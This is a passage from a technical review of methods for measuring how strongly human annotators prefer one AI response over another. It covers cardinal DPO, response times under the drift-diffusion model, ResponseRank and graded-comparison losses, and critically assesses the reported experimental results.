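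They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judgments of one pair, not for the gaps across different pairs.

### Three experiments with cardinal DPO

The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could compare the models as a whole. For each prompt, an annotator chose the better response and stated an amount. Afterwards, the annotator chose between the two models. Each training method then selected a mixture of the models. Whitfill and Slocum counted a method as correct if its mixture gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred.

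In this setting, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while cardinal DPO adds up the amounts and favours the model with the higher total. Across 401 cases, cardinal DPO was correct 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these, the annotator must have been indifferent, so both methods were counted as correct. Cardinal DPO was right in 32 of the other 36.

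This is the study's best evidence that stated amounts contain information about preference strength that win counts miss. However, annotators who had just written down three amounts may have added them up before choosing a model. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results. Ordinary DPO still reached 83.3%, so the order of preference was enough in most cases.

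In the second experiment, the researchers used a reward model in place of people. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences between the reward model's scores, while ordinary DPO learned only which score was higher. The researchers used each method to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences in reward.

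The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so cardinal DPO was trained on error-free measurements of the quantity it was judged on. The experiment shows how useful perfect measurements of preference strength could be, but measurements from people would be much noisier.

The third experiment used the real judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the response that the annotator had preferred:

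| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4.

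Cardinal DPO did better on the pairs that annotators valued more and worse on style, as expected if it prioritizes serious errors. But random guessing would score 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much about which responses people preferred. Both did worse than chance on differences in substance. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost nearly every contest. They report no significance tests for this experiment.

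The results also change greatly with $\beta$, which was 0.1 in the main experiment. With $\beta = 0.01$, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%. With $\beta = 0.25$, both scored 34%. A model that had learned nothing should score about 50%, so 34% suggests unstable training or a small test set. Cardinal DPO matched or beat ordinary DPO on overall accuracy and both weighted measures at all three values of $\beta$, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

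### When people use scales differently

One annotator may call every improvement significant, or offer \$50 where another would offer \$5 for the same thing. Dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation corrects for this if annotators judge similar items, but introduces an error if they don't. Suppose one annotator sees only medical errors and offers about \$100 to correct each, while another sees only typos and offers about \$1. After the division, medical errors and typos have about the same value. Assigning pairs to annotators at random avoids this problem, and giving them some of the same items would let developers check how each person uses the scale.

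Valuing everything relative to the same reference improvement also gives annotators a common unit, but it assumes the reference matters equally to all of them. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with quadratic voting, since two people who each buy three votes may not care equally. Differences between people are less of a problem for Whitfill and Slocum because they want to measure a single developer's priorities. The developer could train annotators to apply those priorities instead of reporting their own.

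Some annotators may have no stable preference strength to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. Rescaling the numbers can't fix this. Repeating some questions, or asking annotators to settle on criteria before they choose, would at least help identify unreliable answers.

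### When exaggeration pays

People who know how developers will use their answers may overstate their preferences. If 60 annotators would pay 2 for A and 40 would pay 5 for B, B leads 200 to 120 in total. But if one of A's supporters enters 100 instead of 2, A wins 218 to 200. Dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation cancels exaggeration that applies equally to all of them, but people can still exaggerate some answers more than others.

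Plain comparisons don't fully prevent exaggeration. When a method infers preference strength from how consistently people choose an option, someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time can appear to care more by choosing it every time. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences, a single strategic annotator can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, one annotator disagrees strongly with the others and gains influence by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

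A method is strategyproof if it completely removes the incentive to misreport, so that honesty is always each annotator's best strategy. With $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then uses the median value for each feature. Someone already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating further. Under certain assumptions about the data and the available policies, the remaining incentive to misreport shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons. But a median can discard the information developers wanted. In the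 example with 100 annotators, the median person prefers A by 2, even though B has the higher average utility.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler rule that answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. As with yes-or-no votes, nobody gains by exaggerating. In the worst case, the welfare loss has no limit, since a majority with weak preferences can outweigh a small group with very strong ones. In four datasets of real choices, including choices between AI responses, the loss was limited because there was no such split between a weak majority and a strong minority. But the researchers inferred preference strength from people's choices, so they could have missed differences that choices don't reveal.

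With a fixed budget of credits, people can still exaggerate a preference, but doing so leaves them fewer votes for other questions. They can also vote strategically by saving credits for a contest they expect to be close, or by coordinating with others. Suppose casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. If two people each spend 100 credits on a different issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If both instead cast 7 votes on each issue, they spend only 98 credits each, and each issue gets 14 votes.

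How much this matters depends on who the annotators are. Activists who want to change a public chatbot's political answers have a clear motive to exaggerate, but paid annotators may never use the model they help to train. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators earned about \$15 an hour, plus accuracy bonuses based on how well their answers agreed with other people's. These bonuses discourage exaggeration but also give annotators a reason to hide unusually strong preferences.

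## Inferring strength from response time and agreement

Labels, votes and dollar amounts all take extra effort from annotators. An interface can record how long each choice took without extra input from annotators, and developers who collect several judgments of a pair can count how many annotators agree. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out that even experiments designed for other purposes have timestamps that reveal response times (*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, 2025).

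### Why strong preferences lead to fast choices

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a choice as a running tally of noisy evidence. While someone considers responses A and B, evidence for A pushes the tally up and evidence for B pushes it down. The person chooses A when the tally reaches an upper boundary $b$, or B when it reaches a lower boundary $-b$. After time $\tau$ the tally is

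$$v\tau + W(\tau)$$

where $v$ is the utility difference between A and B, and $W$ is random noise that averages zero. A larger difference moves the tally faster, so it usually reaches a boundary sooner.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give formulas for both parts of the outcome:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}$$

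With boundaries at $\pm\frac12$, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, and $v$ is the reward gap. The table uses these boundaries, and its last two columns show how many repeated judgments of one pair it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Reward gap | Win rate | Average time, relative to indifference | Judgments needed, choices only | Judgments needed, choices and times |
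|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 130 | 110 |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 550 | 170 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 3,800 | 250 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 550,000 | 500 |

Response time is most useful where win rates saturate. As the gap grows from 5 to 10, the win rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the average response time falls by half. When people are close to indifferent, response times add almost no information.

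The gap is easy to recover because the tally always ends at $b$ or $-b$. Count a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$. The noise averages zero, so $v$ times the average time must equal $b$ times the average choice, which gives

$$v = b \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a learning algorithm on this ratio. The algorithm estimates both averages from many responses to the same question, and it assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Typical reward-modelling data meet neither condition.

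Sawarni and colleagues adapt the idea to pairs that appear only once and to neural networks. They first make rough estimates of the rewards and of the average response time for each pair. They then train the final reward model with a loss that small errors in these estimates barely affect. On a dataset of AI-generated images, this recovered rewards more accurately than training on choices alone. But the choices and times came from a simulated drift-diffusion model, so the test shows how much response times would help if people followed that model exactly.

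Some evidence suggests that real people behave roughly this way. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose between foods faster when their preference was stronger, and took longer over risky decisions when they were close to indifferent.

### Annotators with different preferences

In the earlier 60/40 example with $g = 2$, A narrowly wins the vote even though B has higher welfare. We cannot use votes alone to distinguish this population from one where everyone slightly prefers A.

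Response times can distinguish the divided population from the one with a uniform mild preference. Under the drift-diffusion model, annotators in the divided population take 61% as long, on average, as indifferent people, while those in the population with the uniform mild preference take almost as long as indifferent people.

Dividing the average choice by the average time would still favour A, because the result always has the same sign as the vote. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each vote by its speed. With boundaries at $\pm\frac12$, a vote counts as 8 if it takes 20% of the average time of an indifferent annotator, 3 if it takes 40%, and 0.3 if it takes 100%. The paper proves that the average of these weighted votes equals the average utility difference, whatever the mix of preferences. In the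 60/40 example, B would lead by 0.8. The method needs only one choice from each annotator and no record of who made it.

This removes the welfare loss that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with one comparison per person. Echenique and colleagues show that if utilities are weighted sums of known features, the distortion falls to 1 as data accumulate.

The result depends on everyone having the same boundary. A more cautious annotator waits for more evidence, and so takes longer over a preference of the same strength. Echenique and colleagues estimate the shared boundary mainly from the fastest responses. If boundaries differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one in the population, which is too low for everyone more cautious. Assuming a shared boundary is another form of assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

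The test on real people used almost 14,000 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The goal was to recover the average weights participants put on the amount and the delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate from choices and response times was within about 4 degrees of the target direction, while the Bradley–Terry estimate was within 6 or 7. Both estimates were close, and choosing between two sums of money involves far less reading than choosing between two chatbot answers.

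*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reward models that adapt to a new type of annotator from a few examples. Choices alone cannot always identify the new type's preferences, but choices combined with response times can under the drift-diffusion model. The method needs several annotators of the same type.

### What else affects response time

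Response time includes the time an annotator takes to read. Two long answers about a drug might take 90 seconds to read and 2 seconds to choose between, while two limericks take 10 seconds to read and 5 to choose between. The total times would suggest a stronger preference between the limericks, even though the annotator decided faster between the drug answers. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same on every comparison, but they leave delays that vary at random to future work. For longer texts that are harder to compare, they suggest adding length as a feature in the model.

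Annotators differ in speed, and the same person may slow down from fatigue or speed up out of boredom. Some interfaces ask for ratings or written reasons before the annotator submits a choice, and the recorded time may include the time spent on these. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes deliberate longest over options they value highly but find hard to reconcile.

Even perfectly recorded decision times would not distinguish a strong preference from an easy choice, since an annotator may spot a typo faster than a wrong drug dose but care more about the dose.

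### How ResponseRank works

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use response times without assuming a formula that links them to strength. It needs only a tendency for faster choices to be stronger within a group of similar comparisons. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups within which the times are comparable, for instance one group per annotator. An annotator who takes twice as long over everything then causes no error.
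2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from fastest to slowest. Comparisons with the same time go into separate rankings, and large groups can be split into smaller rankings.
3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to reproduce the rankings, using the gap between the chosen and rejected response as the score of each comparison.

The table shows a ranking based on their example, shortened to three comparisons:

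| Comparison | Chosen response | Response time | Possible reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | A₁ | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| A₂ and B₂ | A₂ | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| A₃ and B₃ | B₃ | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | | | 0 |

The fourth step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. At each place, it picks one of the remaining entries with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score})$. The probability of the ranking in the table is therefore

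$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1} \times \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{0.5}+1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1} \approx 0.16$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, 1.84. Swapping the gaps, so that the slowest choice gets 1.7 and the fastest gets 0.5, leaves the total Bradley–Terry loss at 0.96, because the three chosen responses still win by the same set of gaps. The ranking loss rises to 3.27, so training pushes the larger gaps towards the faster choices.

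The anchor makes the model learn which response won as well as how strong the preference was. Each comparison ranks above the anchor, so its gap should be positive. For a ranking with a single comparison, the formula reduces to $e^s/(e^s+1)$, which is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of $s$. Developers can therefore mix timed and untimed comparisons in one dataset.

### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

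Accuracy shows only whether a model puts responses in the right order. To measure strength, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It takes random pairs of items and correlates the true size of each utility difference with the predicted size:

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true utility and $\hat u$ is the model's estimate. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted differences are a perfect linear function of the true ones, and 0 means no linear relationship. Multiplying all the predictions by 10 does not change the PDC. Because the PDC ignores signs, a model that reversed every preference but got the sizes right would score 1, so the PDC has to be read alongside accuracy.

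A model can also get a PDC above 0 by ranking items in the right order. Suppose three items have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and a model scores them 0, 1 and 2. These scores capture only the order, but their PDC is 0.59. If the true utilities were evenly spaced, the same scores would give a PDC of 1.

The measure also requires the true utilities, which are usually known only in simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of three ways of simulating choices and response times, with 50 training comparisons per trial. They divided the comparisons into five groups and made the response times in each group faster or slower, as if different annotators had judged them.

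| Simulation | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank | PDC, Bradley–Terry | PDC, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 0.50 | 0.56 |

ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry's performance on the full dataset. When the researchers shuffled the response times, its accuracy fell to 67–69%, so the gains came from the response times. Without the grouping step, it did worse than Bradley–Terry in all three simulations.

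The gain was smallest under drift-diffusion, which is the most realistic of the three simulations and has the noisiest response times. Accuracy rose along with PDC, so some of the improvement in PDC may come from learning a better order.

### Results with real annotators

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI responses, each judged by four of 227 annotators. It records how long each annotator took, which response they preferred and whether the preference was slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and tested different signals for ranking the pairs. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. Each result is an average over 30 training runs:

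| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank with random rankings | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank with response times | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank with stated strength | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank with agreement | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than leaving strength out. MultiPref's recorded times include the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their answers. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05. The weak link between time and agreement was largely due to length, because annotators agreed slightly less on longer texts.

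This is good evidence against using the total time from a complicated annotation task. We can infer little from it about an interface where people read two answers, click one and move on. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest testing such an interface.

Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Annotators reported more slight preferences than clear ones, so a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label and contributed only an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

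In a separate test on four simulated control tasks, ResponseRank received exact differences in reward as its signal. Without added noise, agents trained with ResponseRank ended with a higher reward than those trained with Bradley–Terry in three of the four tasks. Each task had only five runs, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### What agreement measures

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points, the only clear improvement on that benchmark. With this signal, ResponseRank matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgments instead of one, so it used about 2.8 times as many judgments in total.

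The agreement score also includes how strongly each annotator stated a preference. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, opposing preferences offset each other, and the total is divided by four, the number of annotators. Three clear preferences for A and one slight preference for B give $(3 - 0.5)/4 = 0.625$. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to agreement alone.

The full improvement required both an informative signal and a loss that used only the signal's order. Using the same scores as target probabilities in Bradley–Terry training gave an improvement of only 0.5 points, which was not significant, and random rankings scored below Bradley–Terry. The full improvement was also sensitive to errors in the signal. Shuffling half of the strength values pushed the score below Bradley–Terry, although rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected.

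These results don't show that the model learned how strongly anyone felt. More likely, agreement helped by identifying reliable labels. A randomly chosen judgment contradicts the majority a quarter of the time when annotators split three to one, but never when they are unanimous. Learning larger gaps from unanimous pairs would therefore help a model predict which response most people prefer. The gains were concentrated in safety, mathematics and questions with several acceptable answers, and at least in mathematics people have good reason to agree.

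Agreement can also be high when each annotator's preference is weak, and low when each preference is strong. If all four annotators slightly prefer the same response, the agreement score is 0.5. If two clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, the score is 0, and ResponseRank puts the pair near the bottom of its ranking.

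## Training a reward model on graded comparisons

Annotators can grade a comparison with one extra click, and some companies collect grades at scale. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in which annotators picked the better response and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Most developers discard the grade, but those who keep it have to decide how it should change the training loss.

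### Four losses

Let $d$ be the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ whatever the grade.

Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$-\log\sigma(d - m)$$

The larger of the two versions tested used a margin $m$ of 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the progressively weaker labels. A "significantly better" pair in which the preferred response scores 3 points higher has the same loss as an ungraded pair with equal scores.

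Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm, where it acts as a weight:

$$-m\log\sigma(d)$$

With weights of 3, 2 and 1, this scaled loss has the same effect as putting three copies of each top-grade pair in the dataset.

Apple's 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* introduced a loss with soft labels. Each grade becomes a target probability $p$ that the chosen response wins:

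$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for the four labels. They object that all three losses need numbers that developers choose by hand, and that none includes a model of how people pick a label.

Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It adds logistic noise to the reward gap, and the label depends on where the result falls among a set of thresholds. If a label covers the range from $a$ to $b$, then

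$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(b - d) - \sigma(a - d)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5, "better" at 1.5 and "significantly better" at 3, with the same thresholds in reverse for the other response. At a gap of 1, the model predicts "significantly better" 12% of the time, "better" 26%, "slightly better" 24%, a tie 20%, and some label in favour of the other response 18%.

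Training fits the thresholds along with the reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every reward gap in the data falls in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so they add a penalty for large thresholds.

### How hard each loss pushes

Say a reward model currently scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. The slope of the loss shows how hard training pushes to widen that gap:

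| Loss | Push on the gap | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $\sigma(-d)$ | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | $\sigma(m-d)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | $m\,\sigma(-d)$ | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | $p-\sigma(d)$ | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | $\sigma(a-d)+\sigma(b-d)-1$ | 0.88 | 0.00 |

With either a margin or a weight, the push to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so neither loss has a minimum at a finite gap. A margin of 3 is therefore not a target for the gap, since the push on a "significantly better" pair is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 3.

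The soft-label loss reaches its minimum when the score gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for "significantly better" and 1.10 for "slightly better". If the model scores a "slightly better" response 3 points ahead, soft labels shrink the gap, while a margin or a weight would widen it further. This matters for weak preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as the one for a corrected typo. Whitfill and Slocum's squared error on willingness to pay also has a finite target.

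With learned thresholds, the loss for a label between two thresholds is lowest at the midpoint of the label's range, which is a gap of 1 for "slightly better" in this example. The top label has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This loss is the same as a margin loss with a margin of 3, except that training sets the margin.

Wang and colleagues criticise the margin loss because it can be high even when the model orders a pair correctly. A "significantly better" pair that the model orders correctly by 1 point has a loss of 2.13, the same as a "slightly better" pair that it orders wrongly by 1 point. With the scaled loss, the correctly ordered pair has a loss of 0.94 and the wrongly ordered pair has a loss of 1.31. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin could lead training away from correct predictions. But the margin loss still pushes the scores of the correctly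 ordered pair in the right direction, so the more likely problem is that this pair takes up training effort that could go to pairs the model orders wrongly.

### When annotators disagree

The losses also differ in how they settle disagreements. Suppose 60 annotators call A slightly better and 40 call B significantly better, and the developer trains on all 100 labels. With the numbers from the table, the fitted rewards are:

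| Loss | Response ahead | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | 0.41 |
| Margin | A | 0.40 |
| Weight | B | 0.69 |
| Soft label | B | 0.12 |
| Thresholds | B | 0.51 |

The margin changes almost nothing here because it multiplies the influence of both sides' votes by about 1.6. The weight turns the 40 strong votes for B into 120, against 60 for A, but it has no effect when everyone uses the same grade. If 73 people prefer A and 27 prefer B, the fitted gap is 1 whether all 100 say "slightly better" or all 100 say "significantly better".

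In practice, developers often combine the labels before training, which can remove pairs on which annotators disagree. Three to five annotators graded most pairs in HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three grades were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero. If two of three annotators call A slightly better and the third calls B much better, the grades are four points apart and the pair is dropped.

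This filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The cleaner labels probably make training easier, but part of the increase comes from deleting disagreements. Those include disagreements between a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones, where preference strength would matter most.

### Margins without new judgments

Grades require extra annotation, as *APLOT* (2025) and *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) point out, so several methods use a model to set the margin instead. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) infers preference strength from the votes of several reward models. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) starts from the reward gaps, and *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the reward model's confidence.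 *Act-Adaptive Margin* uses the probabilities that the reward model, as a language model, assigns to the two responses.

These methods can help with noisy data, for instance by giving less weight to pairs whose label is probably wrong. But they add no new human information, because they compute the margin from the text, the existing comparisons and what the model learned earlier. Ana and Ben, the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, would get identical margins. These methods may also amplify an existing error. If a reward model already assigns a larger gap to a typo than to a wrong drug dose, margins based on its gaps will also be larger for the typo.

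Kaufmann and colleagues similarly distinguish their own method, ResponseRank, which needs an outside signal of preference strength such as response time, from Ada-Pref, which learns a scaling factor for each pair from the comparisons alone. They suggest using Ada-Pref when no reliable signal of strength is available.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a new kind of feedback, in which someone compares two preferences and says which is stronger. The reward gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. These comparisons are close to the judgments about differences that Suppes and Winet proposed.

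### Small gains from margins

Meta tested its margins on a reward model for helpfulness. The table shows how often the model agreed with annotators on new pairs, in per cent:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

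The overall gain was half a percentage point. The larger margins helped slightly more on clear preferences but hurt slightly on the closest pairs. They also pushed the reward scores towards two clusters, one high and one low. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

The differences between columns are much larger than those between rows. Even without margins, the model agreed with annotators far more often on "significantly better" pairs than on "negligibly better" ones, so the grades clearly contain information about which pairs are easy. But the model could apparently get most of that information without them.

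Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's later training treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded pairs with weaker grades. Apple reported that soft labels worked better than Meta's margins. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar recipe for Apple's next generation of models, with a preference loss and separate grades for each response.

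### Ratings or comparisons

Instead of grading comparisons, developers can ask annotators to rate each response separately and train a model to predict the ratings. Researchers could not tell from earlier datasets which method works better, because the prompts and responses differed between the two formats. Wang and colleagues collected ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two responses to each prompt.

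The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with annotators' graded preference between them. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate two responses that are both "mostly helpful".

The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs with known answers:

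| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with plain loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* concludes that the choice between ratings and comparisons hardly matters as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. A reward model trained on ratings scored within 0.3 points of one trained on comparisons with the scaled loss. A model trained with the plain loss, which ignores the grades, scored 1.2 points lower than the one trained with the scaled loss.

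The last two rows suggest that comparisons contain information that ratings lack. Both models had a second round of training with the scaled loss, but only the one that learned from real comparisons improved. This fits the finding about equally rated responses.

The differences are small, though. The researchers tried three learning rates for each method, saved several versions of each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. Selecting versions on the same benchmark used to compare the methods inflates all the scores and makes gaps of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret.

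The evidence that grades improved the final language model is even weaker. Wang and colleagues trained models directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena-Hard, the model trained with the scaled loss won 52.9% of its contests, compared with 52.8% for the plain loss and 52.6% for the margin loss, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. The scaled loss ranked first on one of the two other benchmarks and second on the other, and the differences were again small.

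### Testing learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their losses with the three older ones. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, both of which have seven labels from −3 to 3. With two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, this makes 12 settings. They tried ordinal regression with thresholds that are the same for both responses ("symmetric") and with thresholds that can differ. They also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds up a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the gap. The table averages their results over models and datasets:

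| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings with the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression did best on average, but it led the best older loss by only 1 point on RM-Bench and less than 2 on RewardBench. An older loss scored higher in 4 of the 12 settings. For Mistral-7B on HelpSteer3, symmetric ordinal regression scored 60.1 on RM-Bench, below the margin loss at 62.0, and 74.9 on RewardBench, below the scaled loss at 75.6. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

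The asymmetric and all-threshold versions did no better overall than the hand-chosen numbers. Learning the thresholds is therefore not enough by itself to guarantee an improvement. (The paper's printed formula for the all-threshold loss gives "slightly better" the range that belongs to ties, which would explain some of its weakness if the code does the same.)

### Fewer and smaller errors

The benchmark tables leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss, but Afsharrad and colleagues compare it with symmetric ordinal regression in one setting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model put 433 pairs in the wrong order and the ordinal model put 282, or 35% fewer. This is good evidence for using the grades, but it doesn't show that thresholds work better than a weight or a margin would.

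The plain loss may also have been at a disadvantage because Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data. Meta trained for only one, as did Wang and colleagues, because longer training led to overfitting. Afsharrad and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting the version with the best accuracy on validation data.

Afsharrad and colleagues put more weight on the size of the errors. When the plain model ordered a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points too high on average, and some errors reached 20 points. The ordinal model's errors averaged 0.50 points, and none exceeded 2.5. They conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

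But these are raw differences in reward, and the two models' rewards aren't on a common scale. The paper explains that the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing in the plain loss stops rewards from growing. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 8 would cut its average error to 0.48 without changing any rankings. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical size of its reward gaps, but Afsharrad and colleagues don't report that comparison. The ordinal model may still be better calibrated, but the 87% reduction doesn't prove it.

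### Predicting the grade

A more direct test is whether the model can predict which grade annotators gave. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues checked how often the predicted grade was exactly right and how often it was within one grade. They gave the older methods thresholds too, fitted after training.
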